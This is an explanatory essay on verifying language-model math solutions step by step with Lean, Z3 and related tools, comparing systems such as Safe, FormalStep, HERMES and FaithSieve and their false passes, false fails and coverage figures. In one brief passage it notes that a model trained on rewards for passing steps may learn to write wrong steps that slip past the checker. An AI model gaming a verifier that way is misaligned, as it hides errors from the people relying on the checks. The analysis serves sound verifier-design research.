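To disprove the step from $x^2 = 9$ to $x = 3$, the proof assumes that the step is valid for every $x$ and applies it to $-3$, which gives $-3 = 3$. Keeping the hypothesis $x^2 = 9$ and changing only the goal, to $x \ne 3$, would leave the step undecided. That statement is also false, since $x$ could be 3, so attempts to prove either version would fail. Negating only the goal is still useful for testing the hypotheses, because they contradict each other if a prover can derive both a goal and its negation from them.

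Trying examples is a way to find false statements with less compute. Mathlib users can do this with the `plausible` tactic, which generates values for the variables and stops if it finds a counterexample. If the goal holds for every example it tries (100 by default), `plausible` closes the goal without a proof, much as `sorry` does, so a checker must never count this as a pass. `plausible` also discards values that don't satisfy the hypotheses, which can be nearly all of them when a step's premise is an equation.

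When `omega` fails, it prints constraints that describe a possible counterexample. *omega tactic in lean*, a short tutorial, gives the false goal $a + b > 20$ for natural numbers $a$ and $b$ below 10, and the printed constraints describe real counterexamples. On a true goal about $mn$, however, the constraints could describe values in which $mn$ is not the product of $m$ and $n$. A checker would have to substitute the values into the original statement before marking it false.

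### Four ways to a false pass

A false pass is a check that succeeds although the step as written is wrong or unjustified.

The statement may be weaker than the step. From $x^2 = 5x$, a model concludes that $x = 5$, which loses the solution $x = 0$. If the translator only asks whether 5 fits the equation, the result is true:

```lean
-- The step: "x² = 5x, so x = 5."
example : (5 : ℝ) ^ 2 = 5 * 5 := by
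  norm_num
```

A faithful statement would have $x$ as a variable, $x^2 = 5x$ as a hypothesis and $x = 5$ as the goal. That statement is false because $x = 0$ satisfies the hypothesis but not the goal.

The hypotheses may contradict each other. The temperature goes from 5 degrees to 2, and the model gives the change as 3 when it should be $-3$. A translator that assumes changes are positive might write:

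```lean
-- The step: "The temperature changed by 3 degrees."
example (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) (h : 5 + x = 2) : x = 3 := by
  linarith
```

No positive number satisfies $5 + x = 2$, so the hypotheses contradict each other and imply any statement. `linarith` is especially likely to find such proofs because it searches for a contradiction. Without `hx`, it would fail, and the check would catch the wrong sign. The filter for contradictory hypotheses in *Don't Trust: Verify* would flag this statement.

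The conclusion may slip in as a hypothesis. A rectangle has perimeter 20 and width 4, and the model gives its area as 40. The length is 6, so the area is really 24. The translator introduces a variable for the area and copies its value from the model's text:

```lean
-- The step: "So the area is 40."
example (l w A : ℝ) (hp : 2 * (l + w) = 20) (hw : w = 4)
    (hA : A = 40) : A = 40 := by
  exact hA
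```

The hypothesis `hA` should have been `A = l * w`, which would have made the goal false. A program can easily search for an exact copy of the goal among the hypotheses, but a disguised copy, such as `A / 4 = 10`, is harder to spot.

Finally, the conclusion may be true for a reason other than the one in the step:

```lean
-- The step: "97 is odd, so 97 is prime."
example (h : 97 % 2 = 1) : Nat.Prime 97 := by
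  norm_num
```

`norm_num` includes a simple test for primes and never uses `h`. If the model applied the same rule to 91, which is $7 \cdot 13$, the check would fail. So the check catches a bad rule only when the rule leads to a false conclusion.

One remedy is to replace 97 with a variable. The step then becomes "every odd number is prime", which is false, so it fails the check. But this can also make correct steps fail. "97 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so it is prime" is sound because 97 is less than $11^2 = 121$. With a variable, the statement is false unless the translator adds that the number is greater than 1 and less than 121.

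Another remedy is to look at which hypotheses the proof used. The variant `linarith?` prints a reduced list of them. If the reason given in the step isn't on the list, someone should look at the step again. The step may still be fine, because many true statements have more than one proof.

### Why correct steps fail

A false fail is a check that fails although the step as written is correct. Mistranslation is an obvious cause. In a constructed example, the expressions $ax + 3$ and $x - 5$ have to agree at $x = 2$, and the model correctly concludes that $a = -3$:

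```lean
example (a x : ℝ) (h₀ : a * x + 3 = x - 5)
    (h₁ : x = 2) : a = -3 := by
  rw [h₁] at h₀
  linarith
```

The `rw` line substitutes 2 for $x$, and `linarith` solves for $a$. If the translator writes `x = 3` in `h₁`, the hypotheses give $a = -5/3$ and the theorem is false. A prover could then prove its negation, even though the mistake is in the translation. Trying to prove the negation therefore separates false statements from unproved ones, but a false statement can come from either a wrong step or a bad translation.

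Even a correctly translated step can fail the check if the checker doesn't find a proof. If it tries `linarith` without the substitution, the tactic fails on the product $a \cdot x$. A language-model prover would probably try the substitution, but it may need more attempts than the limit allows. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a limit of 8 attempts leaves 43% of provable statements unproved.

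A check can also fail because of the library. If a step cites a theorem that Mathlib lacks, the prover has to prove the theorem from scratch, even though a reader who knows it would accept the step at once. Even when Mathlib has the lemma a step needs, a given tactic may not use it. For instance, `simp` only uses lemmas tagged `@[simp]` unless the proof names others.

### How much a verdict is worth

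The two kinds of error affect passes and failures very differently, as a constructed example shows. Suppose that 90% of a model's steps are correct, that a correct step passes 80% of the time, and that a wrong step passes 5% of the time. For 1,000 steps, the expected counts are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Wrong steps | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| All steps | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

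$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{720}{725} \approx 99\% \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{180}{275} \approx 65\%$$

A pass is strong evidence that a step is correct. A failure lowers the chance that the step is correct only from 90% to 65%, so if a training method penalized every failed step, about two-thirds of the steps it penalized would be correct. Anyone who uses failures as negative labels therefore has good reason to audit them, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did for *LeanPRM*.

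Reducing false fails does the most to make failures more informative. If correct steps passed 95% of the time, only 32% of failed steps would be correct, down from 65%. Cutting the pass rate of wrong steps from 5% to 1% instead would leave that share at about 65%.

These results also depend on how often the model's steps are correct. If half its steps were correct, 17% of failed steps would be correct, rising to 95% if 99% of its steps were correct. So with a fixed checker, a larger share of the penalties for failed steps would fall on correct steps as the model improves.

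Requiring every step to pass would also be unwise. If each correct step had an independent 80% chance of passing, every step of a correct ten-step solution would pass only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of the time. In practice, failures are probably correlated, since a checker that handles one geometric argument badly is likely to handle the next one badly too.

The 5% is also only an average over the solutions the model happens to write. A model in training gets more reward for steps that pass, so the kinds of wrong step that pass may become more common.

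### Safe: one score from many noisy verdicts

Liu and colleagues designed *Safe* with such errors in mind. A model writes five solutions to a problem and, after the split into steps, GPT-4o translates each step, with up to three attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement. Each step ends with one of four verdicts:

- no check needed, for steps that only repeat or summarize;
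- not formalized, because Lean or the translator couldn't express the step;
- proved;
- not proved.

There is no separate verdict for statements that a prover has refuted, so "not proved" covers wrong steps, bad translations and missed proofs alike.

Liu and colleagues pass the whole sequence of verdicts to a small LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, rather than rejecting a solution because one step failed. The LSTM has two layers with a hidden size of 64 and returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right, and about 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were generally enough. Its output estimates how likely a pattern of verdicts is to end in a right answer. It doesn't score individual steps, and its input contains none of the solution's text.

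The last stage multiplies this number by the score from an existing process reward model, so that a score near zero from either part pulls the total down. A weight controls the balance between the two. Liu and colleagues also tried a weighted sum, the maximum and the minimum, and multiplication worked best. *Safe* then selects the solution with the highest total.

They tested this on MATH-500, the 500-problem sample from MATH that Lightman and colleagues had used, with four different models writing the solutions:

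| Percentage of problems solved | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote of five | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Best of five, LSTM alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best of five, best single reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best of five, best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
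| Best of five, *Safe* | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| At least one of five correct | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The last row shows the upper limit for any method that picks one of the five solutions. The best single reward model was always the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd*, and the best pair combined it with ArmoRM, which scores whole solutions.

The LSTM's results are impressive for a network whose only input is a sequence of symbols, each with four possible values. With Llama 3.1, it matches ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, and beats two of the other three reward models. Some of this performance could come from the number of steps, which the LSTM can also get from the sequence. Long solutions may be wrong more often, and the published comparisons don't control for length.

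*Safe* beats the best single reward model by between 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points. But it combines two scores, so a fairer comparison is with two ordinary reward models combined. *Safe* beats those by 2.3 points with DeepSeekMath and by 0.4 to 0.7 with the other three models. These last three leads are small, since 0.4 points is two problems out of 500, but *Safe* leads with all four models, which makes luck a less likely explanation. This suggests that Lean's verdicts contain some information that ordinary reward models miss.

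Results on two other benchmarks were similar. On CollegeMath, a set of college-level problems, *Safe* scored 3.0 points above the best single reward model with Llama 3 but half a point below ArmoRM with GPT-4o. On GSM8K the gains were at most 1.0 point. Liu and colleagues explain that the models got so few of these grade-school problems wrong that the LSTM had few wrong solutions to learn from.

Liu and colleagues also compared verdicts with final answers, on the solutions they used to build *FormalStep*, their collection of step statements. Of the steps with the verdict "proved", 56.7% came from solutions with a right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps with the verdict "not proved". A single verdict is therefore a weak predictor of the final answer, which helps to explain why they use the whole sequence of verdicts. These figures don't measure how often the verdicts are right.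 If a solution has nine correct steps and then a mistake in the tenth, all nine count as belonging to a wrong solution, even if Lean proved every one.

### What the checks cost

Steps in *Safe* took an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts. Liu and colleagues report that lowering the cap on proof attempts from 16 to 8 reduced the average number of proof attempts to 2.67, with over 80% of statements still proved.

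These two averages are hard to reconcile if the prover makes one attempt at a time and stops when it succeeds. If it proves over 80% of statements within eight attempts, fewer than 20% go on to a ninth, so attempts 9 to 16 can add at most $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ to the average, but the reported difference is 4.3. Perhaps the two figures use different counting methods, and the lower one is best treated as approximate. Overall, Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many language-model queries as scoring it with a process reward model.

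That computing time could instead be used to generate more solutions. Liu and colleagues tested this by letting ordinary reward models choose from more than five. Generating more was still a reasonable use of resources for Llama 3, whose solutions were often poor, but verification was a better use for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They acknowledge that the gain from verification may be insignificant in some cases when the two approaches use similar resources.

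Liu and colleagues did not use *Safe* to train a model, though they say it could in principle serve as a reward. The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. A training update on 64 problems, with eight solutions each and twenty formalized steps per solution, would have 10,240 steps to check. At seven attempts per step, that is about 72,000 proof attempts. The experiments also used solution-writing models and a prover from 2024. A stronger prover would miss fewer proofs and might need fewer attempts, which would make "not proved" a more reliable sign of a false statement. But it would also be better at finding proofs that rely on contradictory hypotheses or bypass the step's own reason.

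## How much of a solution can be checked

In a hypothetical ten-step solution, eight steps make a mathematical claim and two only announce a plan. A translator produces Lean statements that compile for seven of the eight claims. Six mean the same as the prose, and one is a mistranslation. A prover then proves five of the six faithful statements and the mistranslated one.

For the same system, a paper could truthfully report that 80% of the steps are checkable, 88% of the claims compile, 86% of the statements are faithful, or 86% of the statements have proofs. Coverage, the share of all steps that receive a faithful statement and a proof attempt, is 60%. Lean has confirmed what the prose says for only 50% of the steps. Papers on step checking report all of these shares and don't always make the denominator clear, so a high percentage in one paper may describe a worse system than a low percentage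 in another.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes similar distinctions for final answers. An answer can be correct but lack a good Lean statement, or have a good one that the prover can't settle within its budget. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which is about formalizing proofs from the *Elements*, uses the word "coverage" differently. Its "proof-step coverage" is a grade for how much of a textbook proof's reasoning appears in the Lean proof.

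### The FormalStep counts

The most complete counts come from *FormalStep*, which Liu and colleagues built while developing *Safe*. They took 500 random problems from the MATH training set, had Llama 3.1 write solutions, and ran the steps through *Safe*'s translator and prover.

| | Steps | Share of all steps | Share of compiling statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 43,652 | 100% | |
| Statement compiles | 30,809 | 70.6% | 100% |
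| Judge rates the statement well aligned | 24,938 | 57.1% | 80.9% |
| Prover proves the statement | 25,017 | 57.3% | 81.2% |

Liu and colleagues report that 72.2% compiled, but 30,809 out of 43,652 is 70.6%. A total of 42,652, which differs in one digit, would give 72.2%, so there may be a misprint. The table uses the counts as printed.

The other 12,843 steps had the verdict "no check needed" or "not formalized", and the prover's success rate depends on how many had each. Its success rate on steps that needed a check was 81.2% if none of these steps needed one, and 57.3% if all of them made claims that the translator couldn't express.

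*Safe* averages 1.02 translation attempts per step, out of a possible three. If that average covers all steps, only about 1% of them can have used all three attempts, so nearly all of the 12,843 must have ended at the first attempt, presumably because the translator answered that no check was needed. If the average covers only steps with a compiling statement, we can't infer anything from it about the rest. Even an answer that no check is needed is ambiguous, because Liu and colleagues also prompt the translator to recognize steps that may be beyond Lean.

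To measure faithfulness, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each compiling statement with its step. It rated 80.9% of the statements good, 0.4% fair and 18.6% poor. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, which wrote the translations, so it may well miss the same errors. Liu and colleagues say the ratings fit what they saw when they checked statements by hand.

The judge approved 24,938 statements and the prover proved 25,017. These numbers are so close that one might take them for the same steps, but they needn't be. The overlap can't exceed 24,938, and since there are only 30,809 statements, it must be at least

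$$24{,}938 + 25{,}017 - 30{,}809 = 19{,}146.$$

Lean proved a well-aligned statement for between 44% and 57% of all steps. The figure is 46% if a statement's alignment is independent of whether Lean proved it.

Some of the statements are unproved because they are false. Llama 3.1 solves only about half of the problems in MATH-500, so its solutions must contain many wrong steps, and the faithful statement of a wrong step is usually false. Such a step counts toward coverage even though no prover can prove it. The share of statements proved is therefore a poor measure of coverage, especially when a weak model writes the solutions.

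### Proof rates by field

The prover succeeded on 82.1% of the number theory statements in *FormalStep*, 81.7% of those in algebra, 81.4% in combinatorics, 72.3% in geometry and 79.1% in all other subjects. Even the geometry rate makes it seem as if Lean could check most geometry.

These rates leave out every step without a compiling statement. Geometry supplied 873 of the 30,809 statements, under 3%. A step that relies on a diagram and never becomes a Lean theorem can't lower the proof rate. If a field has 1,000 steps, 200 of them get a compiling statement, and the prover proves 145, the proof rate is 72.5%, but Lean has proved something about only 14.5% of the steps. The geometry steps that are translated successfully are also likely to be the easier ones to prove, since a step that reduces to an equation suits both the translator and the prover.

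GPT-4o-mini assigned the field labels from the Lean theorem alone, without the problem. When a solution multiplies the sides of a rectangle, the theorem may be just an equation between numbers, with no sign that it came from geometry. The 873 statements are therefore those that still looked like geometry after translation, and their number doesn't measure how many steps in geometry problems Lean could handle.

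### From steps to whole solutions

A reward that required Lean to prove every step would almost never pay out. If each step had an independent 57.3% chance of a proof, the chance for a ten-step solution would be

$$0.573^{10} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The *FormalStep* solutions may have been much longer than that. If there were about 2,000 of them, which was enough to train *Safe*'s LSTM, the average solution would have 22 steps, and the chance of proving all 22 would be about one in 200,000.

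A more lenient rule would ignore steps that have no statement and accept any solution in which no statement fails. Of all steps, 13.3% had a statement that compiled but had no proof, so a ten-step solution would pass with probability $0.867^{10} \approx 24\%$. The same verdicts give a pass rate of 0.4% or 24%, depending on how the system treats steps it couldn't translate.

Both calculations assume that steps succeed or fail independently, which is as unrealistic here as it was for correct steps alone. If the translator gets a variable's type wrong in one line, it will probably get it wrong in the next. Failures therefore cluster in some solutions, so more solutions pass completely than if steps were independent.

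To see how large the effect can be, suppose that half of all solutions are easy to check, with a 90% chance per step, and the other half are hard, with a 24.6% chance. The average is still 57.3%. But an easy ten-step solution passes completely 35% of the time and a hard one almost never, so 17% of all solutions pass, instead of 0.4%. In general, if $p$ is the chance per step and varies from solution to solution, then

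$$\operatorname{mean}(p^{10}) \ge (\operatorname{mean}\, p)^{10},$$

with equality only if $p$ is the same for all of them.

However, many solutions open with a line such as "we need to find the smallest value", which makes no claim. If every solution had such a line, none would have a proof for every step, whatever the average. So the argument for clustering applies best to the steps that make a claim.

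In *StepProof*, about half of the solutions had no proved step, and more than a quarter had a proof for every step. The proved steps look strongly clustered within solutions, since independent steps would hardly ever produce this pattern.

### Six tactics in a row

*LeanTutor*, by Patel and colleagues, gives a more direct test, because they report accuracy for single tactics and for whole proofs on the same material. Their 150 correct proofs contain 900 tactics, an average of six per proof. If tactics were independent and every proof had exactly six, the share of wholly correct proofs would be the tactic accuracy to the sixth power:

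| Translation method | Tactics right | Whole proofs right, if independent | Whole proofs right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 32.9% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| One step at a time, with a reference proof | 56.8% | 3.4% | 18.0% |
| Whole proof at once | 28.2% | 0.05% | 10.7% |
| Whole proof at once, with a reference proof | 51.8% | 1.9% | 26.7% |

The observed figures are at least five times the predicted ones. Part of the gap comes from short proofs, since those with only one or two tactics are easy to get completely right. But clustering is stronger when the model translates the whole proof at once, even though the lengths of the original proofs don't change. This makes sense because a model given the entire argument tends to either get all of it right or go wrong early.

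These percentages measure faithfulness. A translated tactic counts as right if it matches the reference tactic exactly or leaves Lean in the same state apart from variable names. Lean's own check is less strict. With a reference proof, whole-proof translation produced 50 proofs that Lean accepted as complete, but only 40 that followed the prose tactic by tactic. Without a reference proof, the numbers were 28 and 16. Patel and colleagues call their measure imperfect for whole proofs, and it may reject some reasonable alternatives, but at least ten of the 50 accepted proofs departed in some way from the argument they were supposed to translate.

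The translator also benefits from a reference proof, which would rarely be available in training. The reference proof contained 89% of the tactics that the translator got right. When it didn't contain the expected tactic, accuracy was 32%. A model that solves new competition problems has no formal solution to copy from, so 32% is probably the better guide to accuracy in training. The proofs were also simple and the translator small, which limits how far any of these numbers generalize.

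*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor for university mathematics classes, built by several of the same researchers. It breaks a student's proof into the smallest units that add something new and sorts them into declarations ("let $n$ be even") and assertions ("then $n^2$ is even"). Declarations always get a green mark, since students may assume what they like, but assertions get one only if Lean verifies them. This is a sensible way to give feedback, but a count of green marks would overstate how much Lean had checked. If a proof had four declarations and six assertions, and Lean verified three of the assertions, seven of the ten units would be green.

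### Over 90%, without Lean

*MATH-VF* has by far the highest share. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports that *MATH-VF* could correctly formalize and verify over 90% of the statements in solutions to MATH-500 problems. *FormalStep*'s figure is 57.3%, but "verify" means something different for each system.

*MATH-VF* uses SimpleMath instead of Lean. Zhou and Zhang designed this notation to stay close to ordinary mathematical writing. A language model translates the solution into SimpleMath, then acts as a critic and judges whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The critic can use SymPy for algebra and Z3 to test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. It may also fill small gaps with its own reasoning, and it makes the final judgment itself.

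Their worked example shows why this matters. The critic receives

$$f(x) = 3^x x^2 - 3^x y - 3^x + x^2 - y - 1$$

and has to verify that $x^2 < y$ whenever $f(x) < 0$. It asks for a factorization, gets $(3^x + 1)(x^2 - y + 1)$, confirms the rest with Z3 and passes the claim. But the correct factorization is $(3^x+1)(x^2 - y - 1)$, and the claim is false. With $x = y = 0$, $f(x)$ is $-2$, while $x^2$ is not less than $y$. This may be just a misprint. But language models carry the expressions to and from the tools, so a wrong sign could also slip in during a real check, and there is no kernel to catch it.

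Zhou and Zhang also had a language model translate whole solutions into Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. Two things separate this result from the 90% for SimpleMath. Coq requires every detail, while SimpleMath tolerates gaps, and the Coq figure counts whole solutions rather than single statements. If each statement had an independent 90% chance of passing, only about 35% of ten-statement solutions would pass completely.

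Formal notation and tools made a worthwhile improvement in detecting whether a solution contains an error, but the language model achieved most of the accuracy without them. *MATH-VF* was right for 92.4% to 95.7% of solutions, depending on which model had written them. The same language model was right for 87.9% to 90.6% when it read the prose without tools.

### HERMES: the model picks the steps

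When a system translates each statement separately, the translation work grows in proportion to the number of statements, as *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) points out. One way to reduce this work is to check only the steps that matter most, as Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) do in *HERMES*.

*HERMES* checks steps while the model is still writing its solution. The model is instructed to verify every critical step and selects those steps itself. At each one, it pauses and sends the claim, with its context, to a checking tool. An 8-billion-parameter translator turns the claim into a Lean statement. If the statement compiles, the system translates it back into English, and a language model compares the result with the original claim. A prover then tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel. The translator and the prover each get up to four attempts. The tool reports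 that the step is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the check was inconclusive, and the model uses this result as it continues. The system stores proved steps in a memory and adds the three most relevant as hypotheses to the next statement.

DeepSeek-V3.2 called the tool an average of 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME 2025, a harder set of competition problems. Ospanov and colleagues report "CoT coverage" of 87% and 76% on the two benchmarks, which they define as the share of formalized steps for which the prover found a proof. This excludes steps that the model never submitted or that the translator couldn't handle. The comparable number from *FormalStep* is 81.2%, not 57.3%.

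Human experts judged the translations faithful for 86% of steps on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. Half the steps in their sample had a proof, compared with far more than half of all formalized steps. Mistranslations are probably more common among steps without a proof, so if the reported figures don't correct for the sampling, the rates across all formalized steps are somewhat higher.

In the same sample, the prover's success depends heavily on the area of mathematics. Geometry accounts for 1 of the 50 proved steps from MATH-500 and 16 of the 50 unproved ones. Weighting the two groups by the overall proof rate suggests that the prover succeeds on about 30% of geometry statements, against 95% for equations and polynomials. On AIME the estimates are 58% and 89%. The 30% depends on a single proved step, so I trust it only as a sign that the rate is lower for geometry.

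The effect on accuracy was large for the harder benchmarks. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2, where HARDMath2 is a set of problems in applied mathematics from a graduate class:

| Percentage of problems solved | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 95.8 | 50.0 | 79.8 | 25.6 |
| Majority vote of five | 97.6 | 60.0 | 80.8 | 26.1 |
| Best of five, *Safe* with newer models | 96.6 | 60.0 | 80.1 | 30.3 |
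| *HERMES*, one solution | 98.4 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 33.6 |
| *HERMES*, majority vote of five | 98.6 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 35.1 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50% to 70% is six more problems solved. But *HERMES* also improved on a single ordinary solution on all four benchmarks with both of the other models that Ospanov and colleagues tested. The version of *Safe* in the table uses the same translator and prover as *HERMES*, so better components don't explain the difference between them. *Safe* can only choose among finished solutions, whereas *HERMES* lets the model correct a mistake partway through.

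Verification takes less computation in *HERMES* than in *Safe*. Ospanov and colleagues estimate that *HERMES*, including its translator and prover, needs about as much computation as one ordinary solution and about 80% less than choosing the best of five. Most of that saving comes from writing one solution instead of five. The estimate covers only the neural networks and excludes Lean's running time, which is limited to 60 seconds. If computation is not a constraint, a small model can do better by generating more solutions. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, choosing the best of 20 or more solutions beat *HERMES* but used roughly 28 times as many tokens.

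The tests of different budgets in *HERMES* suggest that translation limits accuracy more than proving does, at least at first. On HARDMath2, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and a single translation attempt, accuracy was 15.6% with one proof attempt and 16.6% with sixteen. Four translation attempts and one proof attempt gave 23.7%, and four of each gave 30.3%. By contrast, *Safe* needed barely more than one translation attempt per step, but it accepts any statement that compiles, while *HERMES* also rejects statements whose English version doesn't match the step. The looser check in *Safe* is part of why translation looks easy in *FormalStep*.

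### Newer models and stricter filters

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a current model, GPT-5.4, and is more selective still. It is designed to find the first wrong step in a proof. GPT-5.4 splits each step into smaller transitions, each with its own assumptions and goal, and gives every transition a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then checks only the earliest transition scoring above 0.6 and a few that come before it. Coverage is low by design, because Wang and colleagues say that checking every transition in Lean would be impractical.

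They also make faithfulness a condition for using Lean's verdict at all. A language model compares each Lean statement with the original claim and assigns three scores between 0 and 1: one for the premises, one for the conclusion, and one for the statement as a whole, which covers problems such as a reversed implication. The total is

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \cdot S_{\text{conclusion}}} \cdot S_{\text{whole}}.$$

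A statement that keeps one of two necessary premises, has the right conclusion and scores 0.9 as a whole gets $S = \sqrt{0.5 \cdot 1} \cdot 0.9 \approx 0.64$. The total is zero if any of the three scores is zero. When the total or an important part of it falls below a threshold, the system revises the statement and tries again.

On 350 olympiad-style problems, *FaithSieve* correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. These gains come from the whole system, which also splits the steps more finely and sends purely numerical claims to SymPy, in addition to checking steps in Lean.

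For single statements, the newer numbers are close to the 2025 shares. *HERMES* has proof rates of 87% and 76%, compared with 81.2% for *FormalStep*, and its translations are faithful about as often. But the test conditions differ, and the effects of those differences partly cancel. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes far fewer mistakes than Llama 3.1, which raises the proof rate even if the prover is no better, while AIME problems are harder than those in MATH, which lowers it. The translator and prover in *HERMES* are also 2025 models with 8 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

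*FormalStep*'s count for whole solutions seems to be the most recent. Its 57.3% comes from running GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter prover on solutions by Llama 3.1. Current models can probably translate and prove a larger share of such steps, but I wouldn't estimate that share without a count of all the steps, including the ones that never reach Lean.

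## Steps that cannot be formalized and how the reward treats them

If a step is never translated into a Lean theorem, Lean can't check it, but the training reward still has to handle it somehow. Even ignoring the step affects what the model learns to write. The best treatment depends partly on why the step wasn't checked.

### Why a step goes unchecked

Some steps contain no claim. "Let's try small values of $k$" is a plan, and "we want the smallest such $n$" restates the problem. Liu and colleagues let their translator output "False" for such steps instead of a theorem. However, a step that looks like a plan or notation can contain a claim. For example, "Let $k$ be the whole number $n/2$" presupposes that $n$ is even.

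Other steps are about the problem's wording or a diagram, such as "'between 1 and 10' includes the endpoints" or "in the figure, $AB$ is parallel to $CD$". These can be wrong, and the whole solution may depend on them, but Lean has no access to the problem text or the figure, so a translator can only write them down as hypotheses. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem for logic puzzles with a training system called SPRING. The model translates the puzzle's clues into formal constraints, and a logic solver tests whether these are consistent and lead to a unique answer. This catches some misread clues, but a misreading can also produce a different puzzle that passes the test.

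A third cause is that Lean or Mathlib has no convenient way to express the step. Liu and colleagues expect difficulties in geometry and combinatorics, and Wang and colleagues write that Mathlib largely determines what Lean can check in practice. For example, "Rotating the board doesn't change the number of tilings" is clear to a reader, but a translator may first have to define boards, tilings and rotations in Lean.

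Many reasoning puzzles use a closed-world convention, in which anything that doesn't follow from the given facts counts as false. Lean's logic doesn't include this convention. If the facts are that Tom is a cat and that all cats are furry, then "Tom isn't blue" is a correct step in such a puzzle, but Lean can't prove it from those facts. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) compared Lean's results with the labels on 187 questions from a closed-world benchmark. They matched on 99.0% of the questions labeled "true" and 36.6% of those labeled "false". The paper suggests adding the convention as an axiom, or using Lean only for the true statements and a different program for the false ones.

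Other steps hide several inferences in a phrase. "Without loss of generality, let $a \le b$" is a good example. If a translator makes $a \le b$ the goal, the theorem is false, and if it makes $a \le b$ a hypothesis, there is nothing to prove. The phrase actually means that a proof for $a \le b$ also settles the other case:

```lean
example (P : ℝ → ℝ → Prop)
    (hsymm : ∀ a b, P a b → P b a)
    (h : ∀ a b, a ≤ b → P a b) :
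    ∀ a b, P a b := by
  intro a b
  rcases le_total a b with hab | hba
  · exact h a b hab
  · exact hsymm b a (h b a hba)
```

Here `P` is the claim about $a$ and $b$, and `hsymm` is the assumption that `P` stays true when $a$ and $b$ are swapped. Assuming `hsymm` makes the proof easy. Proving `hsymm` for a particular claim is harder, and people writing in prose usually skip it. For positive numbers and the claim $a/b \le 1$, `hsymm` is false, so the shortcut is a mistake.

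Finally, the translator may fail on an ordinary claim. Liu and colleagues noticed that language models confuse Lean 4 with its predecessor, Lean 3. For example, the function that returns its input is written `λ x, x` in Lean 3 but `fun x => x` in Lean 4. Such a mistake stops the theorem from compiling even when the mathematics is simple, so they added a list of the main differences between the versions to the translator's prompt.

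A mathematician would understand most of these steps. Guo and colleagues had experts review the proofs from their classroom studies, and the experts judged 1,038 steps correct, 117 wrong, and only 4 too ambiguous to judge. This suggests that steps without a clear meaning are rare, at least in classroom proofs.

### Common knowledge as a missing premise

A step can also be easy to translate but depend on unstated common knowledge. "Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023" assumes that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Mathlib contains much of the common knowledge of mathematics, but not of law, medicine or everyday life.

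Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, deal with this by making the missing premises explicit. They use the logic solver Z3 instead of Lean, and check each step in this order:

1. A language model translates the step into logic and adds new vocabulary if it needs to. After a few failed attempts, the step counts as untranslatable.
2. Z3 tests whether the step contradicts what the system has already accepted.
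3. If there is no contradiction, Z3 tests whether the step follows from the accepted statements.
4. If it doesn't follow, the language model proposes premises from the question, an accompanying document or common sense. The system discards premises that contradict what it has accepted, and Z3 tests the step again.

A language model can also judge whether the premises are acceptable. In the example, it is enough to add the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, which seems to be a mistake. Someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so Z3 would classify the step as unsupported. To find a contradiction, Z3 would also need a premise setting a lower limit on Charlie's age.

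The method was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions to problems from ProofWriter (small collections of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (questions about tax law).

| Percentage of solutions | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass without added premises | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Pass with added premises | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Right answer, among those that pass with added premises | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
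| Right answer, among all solutions | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

Nearly every solution fails the check without the added premises, which makes it almost useless. When the premises are added, a pass is good evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter, but only slightly better than no check on BioASQ. Most solutions still fail, usually because the system can't find enough support for a step.

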